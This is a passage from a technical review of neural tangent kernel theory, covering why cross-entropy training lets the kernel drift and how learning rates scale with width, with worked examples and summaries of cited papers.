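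Yu and colleagues do not prove that the loss goes to zero in general, and they leave the speed of the divergence open. A scaling argument suggests that the divergence is slow. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L and the kernel by c^(2L−2). If late training mostly scales up the weights, the kernel grows as the output to the power 2(L − 1)/L. Since the output grows roughly as log t, the kernel also grows roughly as log t for two layers, and its growth approaches (log t)² for very deep networks.

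Their experiments show the kernel moving during training. The first used six evenly spaced points on a circle with alternating labels, and a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units. Over 10,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, the outputs at all six points kept moving away from zero and the kernel changed visibly, although at initialisation it had become steadier as they raised the width from 200 to 2,000. The second experiment trained a four-layer network of width 500 to tell odd from even MNIST digits, for 100,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.5. The kernel values tracked at three selected points kept drifting from their initial values. Both experiments followed the trained kernel at only one width, so they cannot show how width affects when the kernel departs from its initial values. Neither included a squared-loss run for comparison.

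### Time first or width first

The theorem fixes the width and lets time go to infinity, whereas the original NTK theorem fixes the time and lets the width go to infinity. The NTK theorem also covers cross-entropy, because the entries of p − y never exceed 1 in absolute value, so the loss gradient has a bounded integral over any fixed time interval. The two results are compatible because a wide enough network keeps its kernel nearly constant up to any given time, but at any fixed width the kernel eventually moves.

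Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, make the same point by varying the size of the initial weights instead of the width. They use the exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy once the logits are large. As the initial weights are made larger, the network approaches its linearisation over any fixed time interval. Under squared loss it does so uniformly over all times, so the limits of large initial weights and long training time can be taken in either order, which is not true under the exponential loss.

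Their example is a linear network with D layers in which each hidden unit receives input from only one unit. If all weights start at size a, the network behaves like its kernel model until the training loss falls to about exp(−c a^D) for some constant c. In their simulations, some of the limiting behaviour appeared only at losses far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

A wide version of the two-layer case is simple enough to solve by hand. Take

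f = (1/√m) Σᵢ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²),

with all m pairs of weights starting at 1 and a single training example. Gradient flow keeps each product uᵢvᵢ equal to 1, and the kernel is

K = 4 √(4 + f²/m).

It starts at 8 and stays near 8 while the logit f is small compared with √m. It has grown by 10% when f reaches 0.92√m. At a width of m = 10,000, this happens at a logit of 92, where the loss is about 10⁻⁴⁰.

The order of the limits also determines which classifier training approaches. If the width or the initial scale goes to infinity first, the model is linear, and its direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier of the initial kernel. This classifier has the smallest kernel norm among functions that give every training example a margin of at least 1, where the margin is the logit, with its sign flipped for negative examples. If time goes to infinity first, the direction of the weights converges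 to a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that achieve the same margins. That problem does not involve the initial kernel. For the linear networks of Moroshko and colleagues, only the second solution favours predictors that use few inputs. Even on tiny problems, at moderate initial scales and realistic training losses, their simulated networks matched neither solution well.

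### How long the departure takes

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, give a guarantee for the early part of training. They train the hidden weights of a two-layer ReLU network with the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. To bring the average training loss down to ε, a width of order log(N) + log(1/ε)² is enough, and the number of steps is about 1/ε up to logarithms. Over all those steps, the weight vector of each unit moves at most a distance of order

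log(1/ε) / (γ² √m),

where γ measures how well the limiting kernel separates the two classes, and the log(1/ε) term outweighs the one that depends on N. The gradient of a ReLU unit changes only when the unit switches on or off for some example, and few units are close enough to switching for such a small movement to matter. The kernel therefore stays close to its initial value.

The result implies that at width m the kernel description lasts for a time that grows exponentially in √m. However, the constants are far from practical. With the largest possible γ of 0.5, 1,000 examples and a target loss of 0.01, the formula requires about two billion units for a 97% guarantee.

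A heuristic argument gives a rough estimate, without these constants, of when the kernel changes. The curvature of a wide network is about 1/√m, so the kernel should change by an order-one factor once the parameters have moved a distance of about √m. In the solvable network above, the kernel has grown by a factor of 1.9 at that distance. For one example with k = 1, the distance equals the logit, which is about log t. In the two-point example with opposite labels, the parameters have to move 4.5 units for each unit of logit, because the kernel barely distinguishes the two inputs. The table gives the training time at which the distance reaches √m.

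| Width | One example, k = 1 | Two-point example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22,000 | 110 |
| 500 | 5 × 10⁹ | 1,500 |
| 2,000 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 220,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

Width and easy data both delay the departure enormously, but a kernel that separates the classes poorly can undo much of the delay. If each epoch was one full-batch step, the MNIST run of Yu and colleagues lasted for a time of 50,000 at width 500, which lies between the two columns. Their run on the circle lasted only 1,000 at width 2,000, well short of both columns, yet the kernel changed visibly. Six alternating labels probably need more movement than two, and a change can be visible long before it reaches order one. The estimate predicts the trend with width better than the actual times. It also assumes gradient flow with a learning rate that does not grow with the width.

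Ordinary classifiers probably leave the kernel regime well before any of this matters. *Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the logits by a constant α before the softmax. Since the errors are never larger than 1, the parameters move at a speed of order ηα, where η is the learning rate, and the scaled logits at a speed of order ηα². Changes in the kernel start to affect learning after a time of about 1/(ηα), when the scaled logits have changed by an amount proportional to α. By then a network with a large α has learned a great deal, as in the lazy training of Chizat and colleagues, but one with a small α has learned little.

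They then tuned the learning rate of wide residual networks without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, and the best rate was proportional to 1/α. At that rate, the kernel starts to matter after order-one steps for every α. The α that gave the best test accuracy was often far from 1. The endless growth of the logits rules out a kernel that stays fixed forever, but it is unlikely to be the main reason why the initial kernel stops describing well-tuned classifiers.

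### Two ways to keep the kernel fixed

If infinite logits cause the problem, a change that keeps the logits finite should remove it. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that either of two changes is enough:

- adding a penalty (ν/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖² on the distance from the initial parameters θ₀, with any ν > 0 and any targets, including one-hot ones
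- using targets that give every class a positive probability, with no penalty

In both cases, the network and its linearisation differ by at most a constant times

(log m)^c / √m

at all times and for all inputs in a bounded region, with high probability over the initial weights. The exponent c depends only on the architecture. The theorem needs smooth activations, so it leaves out the ReLU networks that Yu and colleagues studied.

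With the penalty, the Hessian of the training objective in the parameters is a sum of three terms. The first comes from the curvature of the network and is at most of order 1/√m, up to logarithms. The second comes from the curvature of the loss in the logits and has no negative eigenvalues, because cross-entropy is convex. The third comes from the penalty and is ν times the identity. In a wide enough network, every eigenvalue of the sum is therefore at least ν/2, and the gradient shrinks at least as fast as exp(−νt/2). The parameters then travel a finite total distance that does not depend on the width, so they again stay within a ball, as the fixed-kernel proofs require.

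For the single example with k = 1, a penalty of ν = 0.01 stops the logit at 3.4, where the probability is 0.966. A weaker penalty lets the logit move further, and the theorem then requires a wider network. In the proof, the constant in front of the error bound grows as fast as 1/ν³ when ν is small.

Plenk and colleagues show that the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, can have two separate minima with the penalty added, even with a single training example. The penalised loss is therefore not always convex, and where training ends can depend on where it started.

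When every class has a positive target probability, the loss has a minimum at finite logits. The standard way to produce such targets is label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to the others. With a target of 0.9, the loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where the logit is log 9, or about 2.2. Conflicting labels for identical inputs have the same effect if every class occurs among them.

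The proof requires both a finite optimum and training that reaches it quickly. Because the loss never increases, no predicted probability falls below exp(−C₀/y), where C₀ is a bound on the initial loss and y is the target for that class. This keeps the softmax Hessian away from zero in every direction that affects the probabilities. If the limiting kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive, the loss then approaches its minimum exponentially fast, and the parameters again travel a finite distance.

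The lower bound on the probabilities is extremely loose, because C₀ is the loss summed over all examples. With two classes, targets of 0.9 and 0.1, and initial logits of zero, the bound is 2^(−10N). For ten examples this is about 10⁻³⁰, although the predictions end at 0.1 or 0.9. The theorem requires a larger width as this bound shrinks, so we can conclude very little about networks of realistic size from the guarantee for label smoothing.

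The theorem also has a technical exception when there is one logit per class. Adding the same number to all logits of an example leaves the probabilities unchanged, so nothing constrains this common part. The theorem then applies to the differences between logits, and hence to the probabilities. Fixing the logit of one class at zero removes the exception.

Neither change makes the loss squared. With the penalty, the linearised network ends at

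f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/ν) Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) (pⱼ − yⱼ),

where f₀ is the initial function and the pⱼ are the final predictions on the training examples. The formula looks like kernel regression, but those predictions appear on both sides, so one has to find them numerically. The modes stay coupled as well, with one exception. With two classes and equal smoothing, every example ends with p(1 − p) = 0.09. Near the end of training, HK is then 0.09 times K, and the eigenvectors of K decay independently again. In the two-point example, the final rates are 0.9 and 0.009.

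Plenk and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment of Yu and colleagues with and without these changes. With one-hot targets, the kernel values diverged again. With label smoothing alone, they converged, but to values different from the initial ones, as expected if smoothing needs a much larger width. With a penalty of 0.01, they stayed almost constant, even though the network was not very wide. On a toy problem with three classes, the kernel of the logits stayed constant during training, but the kernel of the softmax probabilities changed. This agrees with the counterexample of Liu and colleagues, in which a non-linear output makes the kernel change during training at any width. The evidence is stronger for the penalty than for label smoothing, although the MNIST test followed the kernel at only three inputs.

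### Weight decay towards zero

Few people train classifiers with a penalty on the distance from the initial weights. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, does not meet the conditions of the proof by Plenk and colleagues. They point out that the proof needs the penalty to be zero at the start, so that the training loss can never rise above its initial value. The squared length of the initial weights is about the number of parameters, which goes to infinity with the width. Training with weight decay can therefore lower the total objective by shrinking the weights while the training loss rises.

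The infinite-width equations of Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari show where this leads. For one example with label 1 and a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, they become

df/dt = exp(−2(L − 1)λt) · k (1 − p) − Lλf,

where λ is the weight decay coefficient and k the initial kernel value. The first term is the usual learning signal, multiplied by a kernel that decays. The second pulls the logit towards zero. At first the logit grows like log(kt). Once t is well beyond 1/λ, the learning signal has faded and the logit shrinks back, so the predicted probability returns to 0.5. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari expect the output to go to zero for all common losses when L is greater than 1, as it does for squared loss. Weight decay does stop the logits from diverging, but in this limit it also erases what the network has learned.

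Ordinary training runs are long enough for the effect to matter. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, 200 epochs of CIFAR-10 at batch size 128 give λt = 3.9, ignoring momentum and cuts in the learning rate. The kernel of a two-layer network would have shrunk by a factor of about 2,500. In finite networks, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari found that the number of steps to the best test accuracy was proportional to 1/λ, over six orders of magnitude in the product of learning rate and weight decay. The infinite-width kernel decays on the same time scale. In the theory, performance peaks at that time and then gets worse, whereas a linear model with the same penalty has no such peak.

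Weight decay can also end an early phase of training abruptly. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) studies grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after a network has fitted its training data. It proves that in several set-ups with large initial weights and small weight decay, training first finds a solution that overfits and much later switches sharply to one that generalises. The slow growth of the margin under cross-entropy can cause a similar switch without weight decay, though it may be less sharp.

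## Cross-entropy and large learning rates

Most practitioners use the standard parameterisation and retune the learning rate for each network size. In Yang and Hu's theory, that rate has to fall as 1/m, where m is the width, and this allows only the kernel regime. A network four times as wide should therefore need a quarter of the learning rate, and its features should change less.

Measured learning rates do not follow this rule. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) finds that the best rate often falls only as about 1/√m and that wide networks still learn features. The published learning rates of the GPT-3 models fit a power law in width with exponent −0.648, although depth and batch size also varied between those models. Haas and colleagues propose that the loss function explains the discrepancy.

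### One step at a large rate

Let x be the vector of m activations in the last hidden layer and w the output weights of one logit, so that f = w · x. A gradient step on one example changes w by −ηgx, where η is the learning rate and g = p − y is the loss derivative. This changes the logit on that example by −ηg‖x‖². Since the activations are of order one, ‖x‖² is of order m. If η is proportional to m^(−α), the last layer's contribution to the change is of order m^(1−α), which stays bounded only if α is at least 1. The hidden layers add a change of the same order.

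The gradient reaches a hidden layer through the output weights, which have size 1/√m. The update to that layer's weight matrix is the product of this small gradient and the layer's inputs. When the network multiplies the updated matrix by similar inputs again, it adds up m products of the same sign. Each hidden activation therefore changes by an amount of order

m^(−α) × m^(−1/2) × m = m^(1/2−α).

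This is of order one at α = 1/2. The first layer's activations change by only m^(−1/2−α), because the input size is fixed and so contributes no factor of m.

The table gives the factor by which each quantity in the first step changes when the width increases from 1,000 to 4,000.

| α | Learning rate | Change in logits | Change in hidden activations | Change in first-layer activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
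| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 3/4 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the next hidden layer already changes by a factor of 4, because the growth compounds from layer to layer.

### Controlled divergence

For networks with at least two hidden layers and a fixed number of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps, Haas and colleagues find three regimes under cross-entropy:

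- For α of at least 1, training is stable, and hidden activations change by at most order 1/√m. This is the kernel regime.
- For α from 1/2 up to 1, the logits grow as m^(1−α), but the gradients and activations stay bounded. They call this controlled divergence.
- For α below 1/2, the activations and gradients diverge too.

Under squared loss, there is no middle regime, and training is unstable whenever α is below 1. The results for the bounded cases are proven, but the argument that the other cases diverge is heuristic.

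The two losses differ because the cross-entropy derivative, p − y, never exceeds 1 in absolute value, however large the logits are. Under squared loss the derivative is f − y, so a large output causes a large gradient, which can cause an even larger output. Suppose only the last layer trains, on one example, so that the kernel value is m. At width 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.0015, each step multiplies the squared-loss error by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and training converges. With α = 1/2, the rate at width 4,000 is 0.00075, so the factor is 1 − 3 = −2 and training diverges. Under cross-entropy with label 1 and an initial logit of 0, the first step moves the logit to 0.75 at width 1,000 and 1.5 at width 4,000, giving probabilities of 0.68 and 0.82. The following steps get smaller in both networks.

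Haas and colleagues also state that the training loss stays bounded in the middle regime, but this can't hold for every sequence of examples. If the network gives one class a large logit and the next example belongs to another class, the cross-entropy is about as large as that logit, so it grows with width. Their stability argument still holds because it relies only on the derivative being bounded.

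At α = 1/2, hidden layers learn features at any width, and the empirical NTK changes with them. This is consistent with the earlier result that the standard parameterisation has only a kernel limit, because Yang and Hu count a rule as stable only if the outputs stay bounded, and here the logits grow with width within the first step. In the previous section, the logits grew with training time at a fixed width.

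Adam behaves differently because its step size hardly depends on the gradient's size. At α = 1, hidden activations change by an order-one amount and the logits grow as √m. Controlled divergence occurs for α from 1 up to 3/2. A rate proportional to 1/√m is above the stable range for Adam, so the choice of loss cannot explain why transformers can be trained with Adam at that rate.

### The catapult effect and the edge of stability

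Haas and colleagues first considered whether real networks can train at learning rates too large for the linear theory, before turning to the loss. Such rates violate the fifth assumption of the kernel description, that steps are small. With a fixed kernel and squared loss, the learning rate η has to stay below 2/λ, where λ is the kernel's largest eigenvalue. For a real network, the corresponding quantity is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss. Terjék (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, describes two ways in which networks train with a sharpness above 2/η.

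One is the catapult effect, which Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues described in 2020. Their model is a two-layer linear network in the NTK parameterisation, f = (1/√m) v · u x, where u and v are weight vectors of length m. For one example with input 1 and target 0, the kernel is K = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m, and each step gives exactly

f_next = f (1 − ηK + η²f²/m)

K_next = K + (ηf²/m)(ηK − 4).

The kernel K hardly changes while f² is small compared with m. If ηK is above 2, |f| grows at every step, and f² becomes comparable to m after about log m steps. If ηK is also below 4, K then falls until training is stable at that step size.

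With width m = 1,000, learning rate η = 1.5, and starting values f = 1 and K = 2, the size of the output grows from 1 to 19 in five steps, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 185. By the eighth step, K has fallen to 0.17, and the size of the output is back below 2 and shrinking. With a fixed kernel, the output would have kept doubling in size at every step. At width 4,000, the peak comes one step later. A learning rate that is too large for the kernel model therefore also breaks the second assumption, that the kernel stays constant.

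In 2021, Cohen and colleagues reported the edge of stability. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, starts below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It rises during training, which is called progressive sharpening, and then hovers just above 2/η while the loss keeps falling, though not at every step. In a kernel model with squared loss, the sharpness is constant, so it cannot rise to 2/η at a constant learning rate.

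A model with a fixed kernel can still reach the edge of stability if the learning rate rises, and the small-step assumption then fails. Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026) study a model with fixed random features in *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*, and rescale every gradient step to the same length. The effective rate grows as the gradient shrinks, which speeds up training at first. With large batches, the rate reaches 2/λ, after which the discrete steps no longer follow the gradient-flow solution. With small batches, noise sets a limit below 2/λ. Experiments with linearised residual networks supported the predicted speed-up and its breakdown.

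The catapult effect raises the largest usable learning rate by only a constant factor, so it does not explain the gap between 1/m and 1/√m, which grows with width. In the standard parameterisation, the kernel K of the two-layer linear network grows in proportion to m, so the limits 2/K and 4/K both fall as 1/m. Haas and colleagues reach this conclusion by analysing the same network, and their simulations confirm that the largest stable rate falls as 1/m. This evidence covers only a linear network trained on one example with squared loss.

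### How strongly updates align with inputs

The 1/m rule also assumes that weight updates point in the same direction as a layer's inputs. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the m products would partly cancel and add up to only √m. A rate √m times higher would then be stable, which matches the gap to be explained. Everett and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this alignment weakens during long training.

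Haas and colleagues tested this on GPT models trained with AdamW. They divided the size of an update's effect on the inputs by the largest effect it could have on any input of the same length. This ratio fell during training but hardly depended on width, even after 2,000 batches. If alignment had been lost, the ratio would have fallen with width m as 1/√m.

This seems to conflict with Kosson and colleagues' finding that the alignment assumed by muP holds only briefly in LLaMA training, but the two groups measured alignment differently. Haas and colleagues took the total update since initialisation and divided the amount it stretches the input by the most it can stretch any input. Kosson and colleagues took single updates and divided by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. If an update stretches 100 directions equally, an input along one of them scores 1 on the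 first measure and 0.1 on the second. Adam's learning rate sets the Frobenius norm of the update, so the second measure is more relevant to choosing the rate.

Haas and colleagues also have more direct evidence. With a learning rate proportional to 1/m, the updates accumulated over the first 700 batches changed hidden layers by about the same amount at every width, as full alignment predicts. Weak alignment therefore probably doesn't explain why training at large learning rates doesn't diverge early on, but it may still affect which rate is best for a long run.

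Kosson and colleagues give a reason for alignment to fade. The update from a batch of B examples changes the output on each example through that example's own gradient and through B − 1 interfering terms. Each interfering term is weaker by a factor of √m, where m is the width, but their sum grows as √B, so they dominate when the batch is much larger than the width. Their batches contained about a million tokens, while no layer had more than about 6,000 inputs. In the theorem of Haas and colleagues, the batch size stays fixed as the width grows.

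Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, found an intermediate answer. They measured partial alignment in transformers that rescale their weight vectors to length 1 before every step. When they made the hidden-layer rate proportional to m^(−3/4), the best learning rate transferred from narrow to wide models somewhat more reliably than with muP.

### Experiments with both losses

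Haas and colleagues trained fully connected networks up to width 16,384 for one epoch on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and artificial data. They also trained six-block GPT models with widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096, all on the same amount of text. The largest had 1.4 billion parameters. The table compares the best learning rate with the largest rate the theory allows for hidden layers and, under squared loss, for the output.

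| Network | Optimiser | Loss | Predicted limit | Measured best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 8 layers | SGD | squared | 1/m | about 1/m |
| Fully connected, 8 layers | SGD | cross-entropy | 1/√m | about 1/√m |
| Fully connected, 8 layers | Adam | cross-entropy | 1/m | about 1/m |
| GPT | SGD | cross-entropy | 1/√m | about 1/√m |
| GPT, trainable layer normalisation | AdamW | cross-entropy | 1/m | about 1/√m |
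| GPT, fixed layer normalisation | AdamW | cross-entropy | 1/m | closer to 1/m |

The two SGD rows for fully connected networks are the clearest evidence, because they differ only in the loss. Direct measurements on a three-layer network also matched the theory. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√m, the hidden layers changed equally at all widths, while the first layer changed less as the width m increased and the logits grew as √m.

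Two variations on squared loss help to identify the cause. Applying layer normalisation to the logits made learning rates proportional to 1/√m usable, much as cross-entropy did. These rates are therefore usable because the loss derivative stays bounded as the logits grow, and cross-entropy is one way to achieve this. Applying a softmax before the squared loss did not help on the artificial data. It bounded the outputs but introduced the factor p(1 − p) into the derivative, which vanishes when the logits are large, so learning stopped.

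Larger learning rates improve results only in networks that can learn features. When Haas and colleagues trained only the last layer on fixed random features, which is an exact kernel model, cross-entropy tolerated large rates but the best rate still fell as 1/m. With SGD in the standard parameterisation, deep networks reached much higher training accuracy with cross-entropy than with squared loss. The choice of loss made much less difference in muP, which keeps the logits bounded and lets every layer learn.

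The loss mattered less in the experiments with Adam. Shallow networks trained with Adam could use rates proportional to 1/√m even under squared loss, since Adam limits the effect of a large loss derivative. In GPT models, most of the extra tolerance for large learning rates came from the trainable scales and shifts of layer normalisation. These act like first-layer weights, whose effect shrinks as width grows unless the learning rate stays high. The logits also did not diverge in GPT models trained with AdamW at a rate proportional to 1/m. Haas and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary, which is much larger than the width and so limits how strongly the initial output weights amplify changes in the hidden layers. Controlled divergence is therefore at best a partial explanation for language models trained with Adam, though it is a good one for deep networks trained with SGD.

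### Depth, long training and attention

The exponents describe the limit of large width, and shallow networks can be far from it. Networks with three or four layers, trained on MNIST with SGD and cross-entropy, could use a constant learning rate at all the widths tested, although the theory requires the rate to scale as 1/√m. They recovered from early growth in their activations, but deeper networks did so less easily. For a three-layer network with a small constant rate, Haas and colleagues estimate that the predicted growth would begin only at a width of about 40 million.

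The loss seems to matter for scaling with width but not with depth. *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (2025) proposes a rule for lowering the learning rate as networks get deeper, and reports that switching between cross-entropy and squared loss changes the rule's constant factor but not its exponent. Its derivation starts from logits near zero, where the cross-entropy derivative has an ordinary size, so it leaves out the growth that separates the two losses.

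The theorem also holds the number of steps fixed as the width goes to infinity. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points out that stable activations do not guarantee that the best learning rate is independent of width, particularly when the steps far outnumber the units in a layer. The GPT models of Haas and colleagues meet this condition, with 10,681 steps and widths of at most 4,096.

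In practice, wider models also train on more data. Shigida and colleagues found that the best learning rate scales as the number of training tokens to the power −1/3. Going from width 1,000 to 4,000 at fixed depth multiplies the parameters by about 16. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the training tokens also grow by about 16 times, which alone lowers the best rate by a factor of 2.5. This is almost as large as the 2.8-fold reduction from their width rule.

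Cross-entropy also does not stabilise the softmax inside attention. At high learning rates, attention scores can grow until each position attends to only one other, which destabilises training. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reports that language models trained at high rates risked divergence once their largest score passed about 4,000. Haas and colleagues normalised the queries and keys in their main GPT experiments, which limits these scores. Without that normalisation, the largest stable rate under AdamW fell even faster than 1/m.

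## Theories that let the kernel change

The output equation stays exact when the kernel changes, but solving it then requires a second equation for how the kernel changes. Theorists have looked for one by expanding around the infinitely wide network, classifying infinite-width limits, and solving for the kernel and the outputs together.

The two-layer linear network from the catapult effect is simple enough to compare these approaches. With a single training input of 1, it computes

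f = (1/√m) u · v, with kernel K = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m,

where u and v each have m entries. Gradient flow keeps K² − 4f²/m constant for any loss. If f starts at 0 and K at 2, the kernel is therefore

K = 2√(1 + f²/m).

### The neural tangent hierarchy

Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, differentiate the empirical NTK with respect to time. Call it K₂, because it takes two inputs. For squared loss averaged over the N examples, the chain rule gives

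dK₂(x, x′)/dt = −(1/N) Σⱼ K₃(x, x′, xⱼ) (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), with K₃(x, x′, x″) = ∇K₂(x, x′) · ∇f(x″).

The third-order kernel K₃ measures how much the kernel value for x and x′ changes when a step raises the output on x″. K₃ changes at a rate given by a fourth-order kernel K₄, and so on. In the linear example, K₃ = 4f/m and K₄ = 4K/m, and multiplying these by 4/m gives K₅ and K₆.

The hierarchy is useful because the higher kernels are small. K₃ and K₄ both start at order 1/m, up to logarithms. Huang and Yau prove that K₂ changes at a rate of at most (1 + t)/m, again up to logarithms, for times up to almost √m if the activation is smooth enough. Earlier proofs bounded the change only by 1/√m, although Lee and colleagues had measured a change closer to 1/m. The kernel's random variation between initialisations is of order 1/√m, so in a very wide network the kernel differs more between two random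 starts than between the beginning and end of a short run.

Fixing the kernel of some order at its initial value makes the system finite. Fixing K₂ gives the ordinary kernel model, which the error bound guarantees is accurate until convergence if the width m is much larger than N^(7/2), where N is the number of training examples. Letting more kernels change lowers this requirement to N³, or a billion units for 1,000 examples. Adding still more doesn't lower it further, because the guarantee covers only times up to about √(λm/N), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial Gram matrix, and the slowest mode takes a time of about N/λ to decay. With 50,000 examples, a width of 1,000 and λ = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee ends at time 0.14, while the slowest mode needs a time of about 50,000.

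The truncated equations may stay accurate for longer than that, since the bound is sufficient but not necessary. The proof covers fully connected networks with smooth activations, trained by gradient flow on squared loss. The hierarchy itself holds for any smooth model and loss, with the loss derivative in place of the error, but there is no proof that the higher kernels stay small for batch normalisation, attention or cross-entropy.

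### The first correction in 1/width

The survey by Golikov and colleagues works out which terms matter at order 1/m. It uses a counting rule that Dyer and Gur-Ari conjectured and that mathematicians have proved in certain cases. Take the average, over random weights, of a product of k factors, each of which is f or one of its derivatives. Summing over a shared parameter index links two factors, and the links divide the factors into clusters. If e clusters have an even number of factors and o an odd number, the average is at most of order

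m^(e + o/2 − k/2).

The tangent kernel has two linked factors, so its exponent is 1 − 1 = 0. K₄ has four factors in one cluster, so its exponent is 1 − 2 = −1. K₃ averages to zero, but its square has six factors in two odd clusters. The exponent of the square is 1 − 3 = −2, so K₃ itself is of order 1/m.

At order 1/m, K₄ is therefore constant. It drives K₃, K₃ drives the correction to K₂, and the correction to K₂ drives the correction to the outputs. The errors in these equations come from the fixed-kernel solution, so we can solve them in that order. The table gives the resulting kernel for the linear example at width 100, once the output has reached its target.

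| Target | Fixed kernel | First correction in 1/m | Hierarchy with K₄ fixed | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.00 | 2.78 | 2.83 |
| 50 | 2 | 27.0 | 8.1 | 10.2 |

The expansion fails once the target is large compared with √m. A target of 50 would be odd for a single example, but many ordinary examples have the same effect. In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan solve the two-layer linear network for N perpendicular inputs of equal length. Along the direction of the targets, the kernel follows the same formula, with f² replaced by the squared length of the vector of outputs. If the targets are 1 and −1, that squared length ends at N, so the kernel grows from 2 to

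2√(1 + N/m).

The relative size of the first correction is N/(2m), which is small only if the number of examples, N, is much smaller than the number of units, m. This calculation keeps N fixed as the width grows, so it shows where the expansion breaks down but not what happens beyond that point.

For inputs that are not perpendicular, their first-order formula for two layers works out, at the end of training, to

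K ≈ K₀ + (1/2m) [(yᵀK₀⁻¹y) K₀ + y yᵀ],

if the outputs start at zero. The first term in the brackets enlarges the whole kernel in proportion to yᵀK₀⁻¹y, the squared distance that the parameters travel. The second makes examples with the same label more similar. In the two-point example with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 and targets 1 and 0, the squared distance is 5.05. At width 100, the large eigenvalue grows by 2.6% and the small one by 5%. Targets that align poorly with the initial kernel therefore strain the expansion more than easy ones.

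In the NTK parameterisation, the relative change in the kernel also grows with depth. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that it is of order L/m for L hidden layers of width m, in agreement with earlier finite-width calculations. A network with 50 hidden layers would have to be about ten times as wide as one with five for the same relative change.

The second-order model of Vyas and colleagues fell short of the network's data-scaling exponent, which also suggests that a few extra terms are not enough.

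### Which infinite-width limits learn features

Every correction described so far vanishes as the width goes to infinity. Yang and Hu show that, for the family of scaling rules they study, the infinite-width limit can't be kernel gradient descent with higher-order terms added. For the kernel to change in the limit, the network needs different scale factors.

Their classification gives each layer l two exponents. The layer's weights are m^(−a_l) times trainable parameters, which start with variance m^(−2b_l). The learning rate is proportional to m^(−c). During training, the activations in the last hidden layer change by an amount of order m^(−r), with

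r = min(a_out + b_out, 2a_out + c) + c − 1 + min_l (2a_l + δ_l),

where the last minimum runs over the hidden layers and δ_l is 1 for the first layer and 0 for the others.

The first term is the size of the output weights, which is determined by the larger of their initial value and their accumulated update. The learning rate contributes c. The −1 is the factor of m that an updated matrix contributes, as in the single step at a large learning rate. In the first layer, δ_l cancels this factor. The multiplier a_l counts twice because it affects both the gradient and the network's use of the updated weights.

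A rule is stable if the initial activations are of order one, the initial outputs do not grow with width, r is at least 0, and training changes the outputs by at most order one. The last condition means

2a_out + c ≥ 1 and a_out + b_out + r ≥ 1.

If neither is an equality, training does not change the outputs in the limit, so the rule is useless. Under the remaining rules, the network learns features if r = 0 and has a fixed kernel if r > 0.

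| Rule | r | Outputs | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate 1/m | 1/2 | bounded | fixed kernel |
| Standard, learning rate 1/√m | 0 | grow with width | none (controlled divergence) |
| NTK | 1/2 | bounded | fixed kernel |
| Standard with outputs divided by √m, constant learning rate | 0 | bounded | features, but not in the first layer |
| muP | 0 | bounded | features in every layer |

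In the linear example, muP removes the 1/m from the formula, which becomes K = 2√(1 + f²). Fitting a target of 1 then raises the kernel from 2 to 2.83 at any width, apart from random variation in the initial weights. Yang and Hu reduce the infinitely wide version of this network to four numbers that change at each step, so simulating it takes little compute.

They used the same reduction to compute the limit for Word2Vec, a method that learns vectors for words from text. On word analogies, the infinite-width muP network outperformed both its kernel counterpart and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as their width increased. The kernel limit left the vectors for American cities and states essentially random. This follows from the classification, because training on one task in a kernel limit does not change the features available for the next.

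The division at r = 0 is sharp only in the infinite-width limit. A rule with r = 0.01 counts as a fixed-kernel rule, but at width m = 10,000 the factor m^(−r) is still 0.91. The classification also assumes a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't conflict with the catapult effect, which takes about log m steps to move the kernel. Yang and Hu prove the classification for fully connected networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU, and for any loss with a continuous derivative, which includes cross-entropy.

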